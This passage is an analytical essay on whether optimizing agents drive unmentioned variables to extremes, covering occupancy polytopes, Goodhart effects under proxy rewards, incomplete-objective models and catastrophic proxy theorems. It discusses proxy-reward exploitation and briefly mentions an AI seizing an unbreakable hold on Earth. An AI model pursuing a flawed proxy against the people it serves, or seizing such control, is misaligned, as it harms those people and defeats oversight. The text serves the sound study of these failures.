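For flour or temperatures, what counts as a straight line depends on the choice of variables. The space of lotteries over outcomes is an important exception. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome on some list. If p and q are lotteries, one can carry out the mixture θp + (1 − θ)q by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability θ, then playing p on heads and q on tails. Any description that preserves this mixing must be an affine relabeling of the probabilities.

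The midpoint between two lotteries is always a fair coin toss between them, but the midpoint between two sizes of dough sheet left flour unused.

An agent that maximizes expected utility gives each outcome i a utility uᵢ and ranks lotteries by p₁u₁ + … + pₙuₙ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. This sum is linear in the probabilities without any relabeling. It is also a weighted average of the utilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the agent can choose any lottery, it is therefore optimal to choose one that gives an outcome with the largest utility for certain. The lotteries that give one outcome for certain are exactly the vertices of the set of lotteries.

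Suppose the room can end up at 10, 21 or 35 degrees, with utilities 0, 1 and 0. The lotteries form a triangle with one corner for each temperature. Expected utility equals the probability of 21 degrees, so the unique optimum is the corner where the room is at 21 degrees for certain. This corner is a vertex in the theorem's sense, and its probabilities (0, 1, 0) are all at the ends of their ranges, although 21 degrees is not at an end of the temperature range.

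Avoiding the corners would not make the room more moderate. A lottery with a 56% chance of 10 degrees and a 44% chance of 35 degrees also averages 21 degrees, but its expected utility is zero because the room is never comfortable.

Real agents can rarely guarantee an outcome. Suppose an agent must choose between two boilers. The old one gives 21 degrees with probability 0.9 and 10 degrees otherwise, and the new one gives 21 degrees with probability 0.8 and 35 degrees otherwise. By tossing a weighted coin to choose a boiler, the agent can reach any point on the line segment between these two lotteries, but no other point. The best point is again an end of the segment, the old boiler, with expected utility 0.9. Each vertex of the achievable set is now a choice made without a coin, though its outcome is still uncertain.

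### Policies as points of a polytope

The same geometry applies to agents that act repeatedly. A standard model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each action in each state earns a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state and is deterministic if these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

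Each policy has a list of visit frequencies, one for every pair of a state s and an action a:

ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over times t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Expected discounted reward, multiplied by the same factor, is the sum of ω(s, a) times the reward for (s, a), so it is linear in the frequencies.

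An agent can only spend time in states it reaches, so not every list of frequencies is possible. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) derive the constraint by separating the first time step from the rest. The total frequency of a state must equal (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the total frequency of moves that lead there. These equations are linear, and together with ω(s, a) ≥ 0 they describe a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides. Finding the best policy is then a linear program, a formulation Milosevic and Scherf trace to textbooks by Altman and Puterman.

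A simple thermostat example shows what this polytope looks like. The room is either cold or warm. Heating makes it warm at the next step, and leaving the heater off makes it cold. The room starts in each state with probability 1/2, and γ is 1/2. There are four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Cold, heat | Cold, off | Warm, heat | Warm, off | Total share warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
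| Never heat | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heat only when cold | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heat only when warm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the possible frequencies are exactly the mixtures of the frequencies that deterministic policies produce. Here they form a flat four-sided figure with the four deterministic policies at its corners.

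*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sketches why the frequencies of deterministic policies are exactly the vertices. Suppose a deterministic policy's frequencies were a mixture of two other sets of frequencies. Since frequencies can't be negative, any action with frequency zero in the mixture has frequency zero in both parts. Both parts must then take the same action as the original policy in every state they visit, so they have the same frequencies as the original. Conversely, every vertex is the unique optimum for some reward. Since every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, that policy's frequencies must be the vertex.

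As with lotteries, the linear structure corresponds to a real operation, which here is choosing between policies at random. If we toss a fair coin once at the start, then always heat on heads and never heat on tails, the expected frequencies are the average of the first two rows, (0.125, 0.375, 0.375, 0.125). Dividing each frequency by the total for its state gives a single policy with the same frequencies, which heats with probability 0.125/0.5 = 1/4 when the room is cold and 3/4 when it is warm. Tossing a fair coin at every step would instead give all four pairs a frequency of 0.25.

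Expected reward is linear in visit frequencies but generally not in a policy's action probabilities. Suppose the thermostat always heats a warm room. Raising its probability of heating a cold one from 0 to 1/2 to 1 increases the share of time the room is warm from 0.5 to 0.667 to 0.75. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* where expected reward isn't even concave in these probabilities.

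The guarantee of an optimum on the boundary also requires an objective that adds up rewards. Suppose the goal is for the room to be warm 40% of the time, and the score is minus the squared distance from that share. The deterministic policies give shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, so none of them is optimal. Milosevic and Scherf address nonlinear objectives like this one, including those that reward exploration or variety. At each step, their method replaces the objective with its best linear approximation at the current policy, so the step resembles an ordinary reward problem. The final optimum can still be inside the polytope.

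### The route along the boundary

The shape of the polytope also matters before an agent reaches the optimum. Karwowski and colleagues studied training that maximizes a proxy reward different from the true one. They consider steepest ascent, which always moves in the feasible direction where the proxy rises fastest. From the interior, the path first follows the direction of the proxy. The true reward rises too if the angle between the two rewards, after projection onto the polytope's own directions, is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward may fall.

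They tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids, trees and random processes, with randomly drawn rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization became stronger. A stopping rule based on an upper bound on the angle between the rewards prevented every such fall, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Besides the polytope's linear structure, the explanation needs a metric on the space of frequencies, which defines angles and the "steepest" direction. An affine relabeling can change both, but it can't change whether the angle is zero, since Karwowski and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. The observed falls in true reward don't depend on the choice of coordinates, though a training method that takes a different path might produce more or fewer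 of them.

### Softmax and entropy

Programmers often describe a policy by numbers that can take any value. The most common choice is softmax, which gives each action a in state s a parameter θ(s, a) and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that parameter. With two actions, only the difference θ between their parameters matters, and the first action has probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). This probability is 0.99 at θ = 4.6 and 0.9999 at θ = 9.2, but it never reaches 1.

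As Agarwal and colleagues note, training can therefore approach an optimal deterministic policy only by sending some parameters to infinity, like the statistician's search for a standard deviation of zero. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) adds that, outside of degenerate cases, the objective then has no optimum and no stationary point. This fits the boundary theorem. The parameter space has no boundary and isn't compact, so a best setting need not exist. Softmax reparameterizes only the interior of the set of policies and leaves out the boundary, where the optimum was.

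This can also slow training. With two actions, the first action's probability p changes with θ at a rate of p(1 − p). At p = 0.0001 that rate is about 0.0001, so a policy that has nearly stopped choosing the better action can take a very long time to return to it. Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the policy's probabilities away from 0 and 1, which lets them bound how long training takes.

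Such penalties also move the optimum. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, so rewarding it discourages certainty. Suppose the first action earns 1, the second earns 0, and we add τ times the entropy to the score. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives θ = 1/τ, so the optimum is now interior, at a finite parameter.

| Strength τ | Optimal θ | Probability of the worse action |
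|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.000045 |

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for Markov decision processes and a wider family of penalties. In each state, the best parameters are the actions' long-run values, including the penalty, divided by the penalty's strength, plus a constant that doesn't affect the policy.

Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that an entropy penalty gives a unique optimum in the interior of the polytope. They also show that the reward lost to the penalty falls roughly exponentially as 1/τ grows, which matches the last column of the table. So an interior optimum can be extremely close to a vertex, and an agent that makes the worse choice 45 times in a million will look deterministic to almost anyone.

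Another option is to move the boundary instead of the optimum. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) cuts off the polytope's corners slightly so that an algorithm keeps exploring, and finds that a small enough cut reduces the payoff only negligibly. If the objective is linear and not constant, the new optimum is on the boundary of the smaller set.

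### What a corner implies about behavior

Each vertex of this polytope corresponds to a policy that is deterministic in the states it visits. This barely restricts what the agent does, because any deterministic policy is optimal if the reward is 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The policy then gets the maximum reward at every step, and any policy with different frequencies gets less. With two actions and 512 states, the size of the largest random processes that Karwowski and colleagues tested, there are 2⁵¹² deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵⁴. They include both ordinary and destructive behavior.

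The thermostat that heats only when the room is cold is one of these vertices because it always responds to a cold room in the same way. Yet it keeps the room warm for half of the discounted time, the midpoint of the possible range from 25% to 75%.

A corner does restrict how often the agent takes each action. Müller and Cayci recall that a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions with the highest long-run value in each state. So in every state it visits, an optimal agent never takes an action that is even slightly worse than the best one. Suppose the thermostat can also send its owner a temperature reading while it heats the room, which uses a little more electricity. If the reward counts electricity but not the owner's wish to be informed, the optimal thermostat never sends a reading, even though sending one would leave the room just as comfortable.

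## When is an unmentioned variable driven to the end of its range?

As we saw with the diamond-shaped feasible set, an optimum on the boundary doesn't determine where an unmentioned variable will end up. Even with a single shared budget, that depends on how we describe the options.

Suppose an AI system has one hour of computing time. It spends x hours drafting answers and y hours checking them, so x + y ≤ 1, and neither number can be negative. Its objective is to draft for as long as possible. The best plan is (1, 0), an hour of drafting and no checking.

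We need x and one other number to describe a plan completely. Here are three candidates for the other number, assuming drafting uses 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity per hour and checking uses 2.

| Second variable | Meaning | Range | Value at the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | hours of checking | 0 to 1 | 0, the minimum |
| x + y | hours the computer is busy | 0 to 1 | 1, the maximum |
| x + 2y | electricity used | 0 to 2 | 1, the middle |

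All three descriptions have the same feasible plans, objective and best plan. The objective is x, which doesn't depend on the second variable, so the second variable is unmentioned in each. Yet in the best plan, that variable is at its minimum, at its maximum or halfway between, depending on which quantity we choose as the second variable.

More generally, the second variable could be ax + by for any b other than zero. Its values at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0, a and b, so at the best plan, (1, 0), it is away from both ends of its range exactly when a is strictly between 0 and b. If we picked the direction of (a, b) at random, with all angles equally likely, this would happen a quarter of the time, but the problem gives us no reason to pick it that way.

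Whether the objective omits a variable depends on which variables we use to describe the world. The objective x omits y, but if we replace x with the busy time t = x + y, the same objective becomes t − y, which includes both t and y.

### The trade-off condition

Checking falls to zero because it competes with drafting. More generally, let m be the mentioned variable, which the optimizer maximizes, and let u be the unmentioned one. Let M(u) be the largest feasible value of m for a given value of u. The optimizer chooses the u at which M(u) is largest. If M(u) decreases over the whole range of u, so that increasing m always requires reducing u, then u ends up at its minimum. If M(u) increases over the whole range, u ends up at its maximum.

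M(y) = 1 − y falls with hours of checking, and M(t) = t rises with busy time. For electricity e, M(e) = e up to 1 kilowatt-hour, because the system can use all of that electricity for drafting. Beyond that the hour is full, and using more electricity means replacing drafting with checking, so M(e) = 2 − e and the peak is at 1 kilowatt-hour, in the middle of the range.

The same function explains the earlier examples. In the bakery with one sack of flour, M(y) = 10 − y, so cake falls to zero. With two separate flours, M(y) = 10 for every y, so the objective does not determine y. In the diamond, M(y) = 10 − |y − 5|, which peaks at y = 5, the midpoint of the range. All of these optima are on the boundary, as the boundary theorem requires, but only the first example meets the trade-off condition.

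The condition still holds if each variable is separately rescaled by a monotone function. If we record q = √y instead of y, then M(q) = 1 − q², which still falls as q increases. If the new scale is reversed, such as by recording the hours *not* spent checking, M rises and the new variable goes to its maximum.

Mixing variables can make the condition fail because it changes which options M compares. Two plans with the same amount of checking generally use different amounts of electricity. So although more drafting always means less checking, that trade-off doesn't carry over to every quantity we could compute from them.

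### A model where everything competes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build this competition into their model of a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. They make four assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every one of the L attributes.
- The robot's objective, the proxy, is continuous and rises with each attribute it mentions, but it leaves out at least one.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute. C works like the cost of a state, with a fixed budget.
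- Each attribute has a fixed lower bound.

They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to increase a mentioned attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the state wasn't optimal. In the computing example, a robot at (0.8, 0.2) can spend 0.1 fewer hours checking and 0.1 more hours drafting.

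The trade-off condition holds whenever C rises with every attribute. The computing example satisfies this assumption, with C = x + y − 1 and both lower bounds at zero. If we replace y with the busy time t = x + y, C becomes t − 1, which no longer rises with x, and the lower bound on y becomes t ≥ x.

The cost is now t − 1, which no longer rises with x because drafting more at a fixed busy time only displaces checking. The bound y ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ x, which isn't a fixed lower bound on t. Whether utility still rises with every attribute depends on the person's values: x + 2y becomes 2t − x, which falls with x, while 2x + y becomes x + t, which rises with both. The assumption about the proxy still holds, since the proxy is still x, but the conclusion fails because t is at its maximum. The swap fails too, since lowering t from 1 while keeping x at 1 would require a negative amount of checking.

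No choice of cost function can fix this. The plan x = 1, t = 1 is feasible, so its cost is at most zero. If cost rises with t, the plan x = 1, t = 0 costs even less. It also respects any fixed lower bounds, because t = 0 is feasible when x = 0. The model would therefore count this plan as feasible, even though it means checking for minus one hour. The model requires that the robot can lower any attribute down to its bound without changing the others. The robot can do this when the attributes are drafting and checking time, but not when they are drafting and busy time.

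The same dependence appears in their example of a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four must add up to at most 100. (Each attribute's lower bound is taken to be zero, because the squares rise with the attributes only above zero.) If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the optimum sets each of these to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. Total utility is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if all four equal 5. But if the designers had replaced well-being in their list of variables with the total of the squares, which stands for the attention and screen space used, that total would be an unmentioned variable at its maximum of 100.

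Their proposed remedies also depend on which attributes are listed. One remedy is for the robot to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and they prove that gains in a suitable proxy are then gains in utility. Suppose utility is x + 2y and the computer starts at (0.3, 0.3), where utility is 0.9. If the robot maximizes x with checking held fixed, it ends at (0.7, 0.3) and utility rises to 1.3. If it maximizes x with busy time held fixed, it ends at (0.6, 0) and utility falls to 0.6. When the attributes are drafting and busy time, x is no longer a suitable proxy, but a designer who had listed only those two might not know that.

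Another remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy so it tracks the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", the slope of utility divided by the slope of cost. Rescaling each attribute separately multiplies both of its slopes by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. When busy time is on the list, however, the slope of cost in x is zero, so the ratio for x is undefined.

### When is the minimum bad?

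An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines what further assumptions are needed to conclude that optimizing the proxy does harm. He also observes that the theorem about lower bounds doesn't use the assumption that true utility rises with each attribute. That assumption matters only for deciding whether the result is bad.

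Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's answer is a compactness condition. For every utility level, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and reach at least that level must be closed and bounded, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. They prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee that, for every utility level, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility to that level or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute's lower bound is low enough.

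Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, the cost constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, both features are at least zero, and true utility is x + y. Maximizing the proxy, x, leads to about (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. This is a loss from a start at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain from a start at (2, 2), where utility is 4. The condition holds in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off.

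The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible level. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. For any utility level below zero, every state within the cost constraint now meets that level, and the set of these states is unbounded, so compactness fails. The best state and the state that maximizes x are still the same as before. The condition still holds when y is replaced with x + y, but it can fail when the scale of utility changes.

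Neth proposes two conditions that depend less on that scale. Minimal Balance requires that in every state that is best for people, some unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state that minimizes that feature is worse than the start. Combined with the theorem about lower bounds, Minimal Balance implies that the proxy's optimum isn't the best state, and Actual Balance implies that the optimum is worse than the start. In Neth's example, Actual Balance correctly holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2).

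This is a clear improvement, but both conditions still refer to the minimum of a listed feature. If we again replace y with x + y and start at (2, 2), the new feature equals 4 at the start, and its minimum of 0 occurs only at (0, 0), where utility is 0. Actual Balance then holds, yet maximizing x raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition gives a false alarm because the theorem it relies on no longer applies.

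Neth's classification of proxies also depends on how we describe states. He defines a subset proxy as one that depends on only some of the relevant features, and contrasts it with a proxy that uses all of them in a simpler formula, such as x + y when the true utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights. Suppose the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is x + y. If we describe states by t = x + y and y, the true utility is t + y and the proxy is t, which is a subset proxy because it omits y.

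In a footnote, Neth compares choosing a utility function to a dispute about induction. Nelson Goodman objected that formal systems of inductive logic give reasonable results only if someone has first chosen reasonable basic predicates. His best-known example of a bad predicate is "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Rudolf Carnap agreed that a separate theory would have to supply the predicates. The comparison seems to fit choosing the list of features at least as well as choosing the utility function.

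### Catastrophe without attributes

Winter Cross and three colleagues use no attributes in two of the three models in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In all three, researchers test whether an agent's values are close enough to human values, then let the agent optimize the world. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it drives expected human value to the lowest possible level as the optimizer's power grows without limit.

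In the finite model, the world has |X| states, and both humans and the agent give each state a value from 0 to 1. The agent passes the test if its values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose human values vary but never reach 1. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least 1/|X|.

If β is smaller than that, the agent can't disagree with humans about even one state, so its values are the same as theirs. Otherwise, a proxy can give the worst state the value 1 and agree with humans about every other state. Since no other state reaches 1, a strong enough optimizer will end up in the worst state.

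For example, an agent controls two railway switches, and two trains are approaching. Humans rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. If the test allows disagreement about a quarter of the states, an agent that rates the crash 1 can pass.

This result doesn't depend on any list of variables and holds under every one-to-one relabeling of the states, but it does depend on how we count them. Suppose the railway's log divides the state in which both trains go straight into ten, according to the minute they arrive. There are now 13 states instead of four, though nothing about the trains has changed. With four states, a test with a tolerance of 10% excludes every mistaken agent, because a single state is 25% of the total. With 13, an agent that is wrong only about the crash passes, because 1/13 is less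 than 10%. The share of states on which two value functions disagree requires a measure, and here the measure comes from how someone divided up the possibilities.

The threshold also depends on the scale of values. When some states are perfect, with a value of 1, and human values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must differ from human values on every perfect state and at least one other state. If it matched them on a perfect state, that state would tie for the top, and some optimizers would choose it. If it differed only on perfect states, it would still rank the middling states above the worst ones. Dividing the railway's values by 0.9 raises the straight route's value to 1 and doubles the threshold from 1/4 to 2/4. Cross and colleagues therefore assume that humans and the agent share a scale where 0 is the worst imaginable state and 1 is the best.

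The continuous model depends less on how the world is described. Its states are the points of [0, 1]ⁿ, which Cross and colleagues defend as a natural choice because it can represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and reach both 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if, at a randomly drawn state, the probability that it differs from the human value function by more than α is less than β. The theorem is that for every human value function, and for all α and β strictly between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes.

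Such a proxy can be built from the human values by capping them slightly below 1 and adding a narrow spike that reaches 1 at a worst state. A second spike, down to 0 at some other state, keeps the proxy on the same scale. The spikes can be so narrow that the test almost never samples them, but an optimizer with enough power will still find the one state with value 1.

The theorem holds for any probability density the test uses. A smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse turns one density into another and one narrow spike into another, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates or on how they weight the states. The theorem does require that the test have zero probability of sampling exactly the chosen worst state. If the test always sampled the only worst state, no passing proxy could be fully catastrophic, though some could still bring human value as close to 0 as we like.

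This kind of catastrophe also doesn't require any variable to be extreme. If the world is a single number x from 0 to 1 and human value is |2x − 1|, the worst state is x = 0.5, so the spike goes there. That state isn't an endpoint, so no continuous variable that gives each state a different value is at an end of its range there.

The theorem is general, but it only shows that bad proxies exist. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), a post about the paper, Cross agrees that the spiked proxy isn't especially natural and that the results don't show how often training would produce one. Estimating this would require a probability for each possible proxy. The obvious choice is to make simpler proxies more probable, but a proxy's simplicity depends on the language we write it in. Cross reports that changing the language, which amounts to changing the choice of universal computer,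 can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

A stricter test would exclude the spike. If the agent's values never differ from human ones by more than ε in any state, then human value at the agent's favorite state is within 2ε of the best possible, because the two can differ by at most ε at that state and at most ε at the state humans value most. This bound holds however we label the states. But Cross's post argues that guaranteeing it isn't feasible, since a change in a tiny region can break it.

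### Attributes and the frontier

Neth points out that a proxy can include everything people care about and still weigh it differently. In the third model, Cross and colleagues ask how much harm such a proxy can do. The model uses attributes again, each a function that assigns a number to every state of the world. Human value rises with every attribute, and so does the proxy, which they call a tradeoff proxy.

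The answer depends on the Pareto frontier, which is the set of feasible states that no other feasible state dominates. One state dominates another if it is at least as high in every attribute and higher in at least one. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of feasible attribute values is bounded, some tradeoff proxy lowers human value to η or below exactly when some state on the frontier has value η or less. They include limits of feasible states, in case the set lacks some of its boundary. A proxy that rises with every attribute never scores highest at a dominated state, but for any point on the frontier, they construct a proxy that scores higher there than anywhere else.

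Changing the attributes can change the frontier. Suppose only two states are feasible, with attributes (x, y) equal to (3, 1) and (2, 3). Neither dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. If human value is x + 2y, the states are worth 5 and 8. Their scores on the proxy 3x + y are 10 and 9, so maximizing the proxy selects the worse state.

If we now use x + y and y as the attributes, the states become (4, 1) and (5, 3), and the second dominates the first. Human value is the sum of the new attributes, so it still meets the model's assumptions. Every tradeoff proxy now ranks the better state higher. The proxy 3x + y is no longer a tradeoff proxy, because in the new attributes it equals 3(x + y) − 2y, which falls with y. Guaranteeing that the agent cares about everything we care about is now a stronger condition, because it requires the agent to care more about y than about x.

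Such mixtures can be natural things to measure. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and can buy better ingredients only by serving fewer meals. Suppose it can serve 100 meals and satisfy 90% of the diners, or serve 200 and satisfy 60%. We could reasonably measure satisfaction as either the percentage or the number of diners satisfied. If we use the percentage, neither option dominates. If we use the number, the options have 90 and 120 satisfied diners, so serving 200 meals dominates. But if serving the largest possible number of meals leaves nobody satisfied, that option stays on the frontier under either measure, because no other option serves as many meals.

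The frontier stays the same when the attributes are rescaled separately, as long as higher still means better, but it doesn't generally stay the same when they are mixed. The same is true of the trade-off condition, because both depend on what an agent must give up in one listed quantity to get more of another.

Cross and colleagues give examples of attributes ranging from happiness to the number of cats, and the post adds that each attribute could be one person's value function. In the post, Cross grants that the same human values can be split into attributes in many ways, and says that the guarantee applies to whichever split is used.

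This is a fair defense of the theorem, which is true for every split that meets its assumptions, but it is less helpful for judging how much danger there is. If human value itself were the only attribute, for example, every tradeoff proxy would rank the states exactly as humans do, and the theorem would show no danger. To apply the theorem to a real system, we would first need a reason to prefer one split, perhaps based on how the agent acts on the world. We would also need to know that training guarantees the agent cares about those attributes rather than some mixture of them.

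## What counts as a variable when an agent acts on the world?

We need to know what counts as a variable before we can choose between lists of them. In debates about Russell's claim, "variable" can mean at least three things: a setting the agent controls, such as a heater's power; an attribute of the resulting world state, such as the room's temperature; or a weight, one of the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network.

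### Weights, controls and attributes

Some critics reject Russell's claim because most neural network weights don't grow to extreme values, even though training optimizes the network very strongly. In theory, if the starting weights are set in a particular way, the average change in a weight approaches zero as the network becomes infinitely wide. Normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, are an exception, since their weights can grow into the hundreds in some designs.

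Even if this is right, it addresses a different claim. Russell was worried about the state of the world after a system has optimized it, and moderate weights are compatible with almost any such state. Suppose a thermostat's only stored number is a target of 40 degrees. With the window shut, it will run the 3-kilowatt heater at full power indefinitely and hold the room at 29 degrees, the hottest the room can get, even though nothing inside the thermostat is extreme. Weights are also poor examples of unmentioned variables, because the training score depends on nearly all of them.

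The same critics make a more relevant objection, that strong training toward a score doesn't always produce a system that pursues that score. Training optimized the language model GPT-3 very strongly to predict text, but if someone asks it to choose its own training data, it doesn't default to the most predictable text available. This casts doubt on whether a trained network is the kind of optimizer Russell had in mind, whatever its weights are.

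The baker's two amounts of flour can serve as both controls and attributes, which makes the two easy to confuse. In the heated room, they are different variables. The controller sets the heater's power h and the window's opening w, and physics then determines the temperature, the freshness of the air and the electricity bill. Because only two controls determine these three attributes, the possible outcomes form a thin sheet in the three-dimensional space of attributes. As with the slack variable, every outcome is then on the boundary by the usual definition, whatever the controller is trying to do.

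### An agent that can't set the world freely

The baker can write down any affordable plan, cross it out and try another, but an agent in the real world can't. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online post, disputes Russell's sentence partly for this reason. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a person.) The writer argues that omitted variables are likely to take extreme values only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. Even a brilliant paperclip maximizer would be ignorant of a great deal. Undiscovered physics might make its plan a bad one, or distant adversaries might notice its power output and destroy it. Many such agents would therefore avoid irreversible steps, study the universe first, and make paperclips only from resources they could safely spare.

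This kind of caution can follow from the objective itself. Suppose an irreversible plan makes 100 paperclips, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would make it produce none. A safer plan always makes 80. Carrying out the irreversible plan at once yields 90 paperclips on average. Checking for the flaw first reduces output by one paperclip, but lets the agent switch to the safer plan if it finds the flaw, so the average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 − 1 = 97.

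But in nine cases out of ten, this agent looks, finds nothing and carries out the irreversible plan anyway. The writer expects something similar and concedes that the rampant production of paperclips "will come eventually" and that the agent's caution probably doesn't make human survival more likely. Looking can also be drastic. One reader replied that an agent might want a decent chunk of Earth's resources to build a better telescope.

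Another reader objected that the post doesn't address the underlying claim from optimization theory. The writer answered that textbook methods can try any value, regardless of what they tried before, whereas in the world, reaching some states makes others unreachable. If a black hole swallowed Earth, no later action could bring Earth back.

Irreversibility limits which states an agent can revisit, but not which policies it can choose. The visit frequencies of policies in a Markov decision process form a polytope whether or not moves between states are reversible, so expected reward still has an optimum at a vertex. Irreversibility does show that we can't treat world states as options the agent can choose directly.

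The writer's objection to the wording seems stronger. The writer calls "extreme values of unconstrained variables" not very well defined, and suggests asking instead whether an agent keeps to states it can reverse. But reversibility also depends on how we describe the state. If the state includes the whole universe, physics may never allow an exact return, so the agent has to reason about some part of it, such as matter at a certain scale. A broken vase that has been glued back together is restored if we track vases, but not if we track molecules.

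The writer found it unclear whether reversible actions tend to leave variables at moderate values. Judgments of extremeness can differ widely. Another reply describes an AI that gains an unbreakable hold on Earth by nonlethal means, and remarks that this isn't extreme by cosmic standards.

### Variables as functions, descriptions as factorizations

We can define "variable" precisely without deciding which variables matter. A variable is a function that assigns a value to each state in S, the set of world states. If we only care about which states a variable distinguishes, we can ignore the names of its values and treat it as a partition of S, a division into non-overlapping groups. A set of six states has 203 partitions, so even a tiny world has far more variables than anyone would list.

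A description needs several variables that together pick out each state. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, defines a factorization of S as a set of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that choosing one group from each partition always leaves exactly one state. (The definition differs slightly for sets with fewer than two states.)

For example, suppose a room is cold, mild or hot, and its window is open or shut. Temperature and window factor the six states, but so does any way of arranging the states in a grid with two rows and three columns, with row and column as the variables. Reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the factorization, so the 6! = 720 ways to fill the grid give 720 / (2! × 3!) = 60 factorizations. The trivial factorization, whose single variable gives each state its own value, brings the total to the 61 that Garrabrant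 lists.

If the house can also burn down, after which it has neither a window nor a room temperature, there are seven states. The numbers of groups in a factorization multiply to the number of states, and seven is prime, so only the trivial factorization is left. We could keep temperature and window and add "house standing", but then some combinations of values, such as an open window in a burned-down house, would correspond to no state. The railway log also leaves only the trivial factorization, because it raised the number of states from four to 13, which is also prime.

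For most lists of attributes, some combinations of values are impossible. If the baker works in whole kilograms, there are 121 pairs of bread and cake amounts from 0 to 10, but only 66 use 10 kg of flour or less. Bread and cake therefore factor the full set of 121 pairs but not the feasible set of 66.

The corner-solution argument depends on these missing combinations. If a list of variables factors the feasible set, every combination of their values is feasible. If the objective also depends on only some of the variables, changing any of the others in a best option gives another feasible option with the same score, which is also a best option. The objective therefore never pushes those other variables toward particular values. The two separate flours in the bakery were an example.

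This makes it harder to rescue the argument by finding the right variables. A natural reason to call variables the right ones is that they can vary independently, but an agent drives an unmentioned variable to an extreme only if that variable can't vary independently of the others.

### What an objective omits

As we saw, drafting time x is an objective that depends on one variable, but it depends on two when we write it as t − y, where t is busy time and y is checking time. Conversely, near any point where a smooth objective isn't stationary, we can use the objective itself as a coordinate. It then depends on exactly one variable, even if it captures everything people care about.

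Suppose again that people's utility in the computing example is W = x + 2y. If we describe plans by W and x, the perfect objective W omits x. The best plan is an hour of checking, which puts x at its minimum of 0 but gives nobody a reason to complain. If we instead describe plans by t and y, the flawed objective t − y includes both variables, but it still leads to an hour of unchecked drafts.

When an objective depends only on x₁, one of n variables, a rotation can make it depend on all n new variables u₁, …, uₙ, because x₁ can equal (u₁ + … + uₙ)/√n.

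So we can't determine whether an objective is flawed by counting the variables it omits. A better test is whether it can give the same score to two states that people value differently. Under the objective x, half an hour of drafting scores 0.5 whether the computer spends the remaining half hour checking or doing nothing, but people value the two plans at 1.5 and 0.5. No one-to-one relabeling of the plans changes this. Some flawed objectives still pass the test. For example, −W gives two states the same score only when W does, but it ranks states in the reverse order.

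### Grue and the weather

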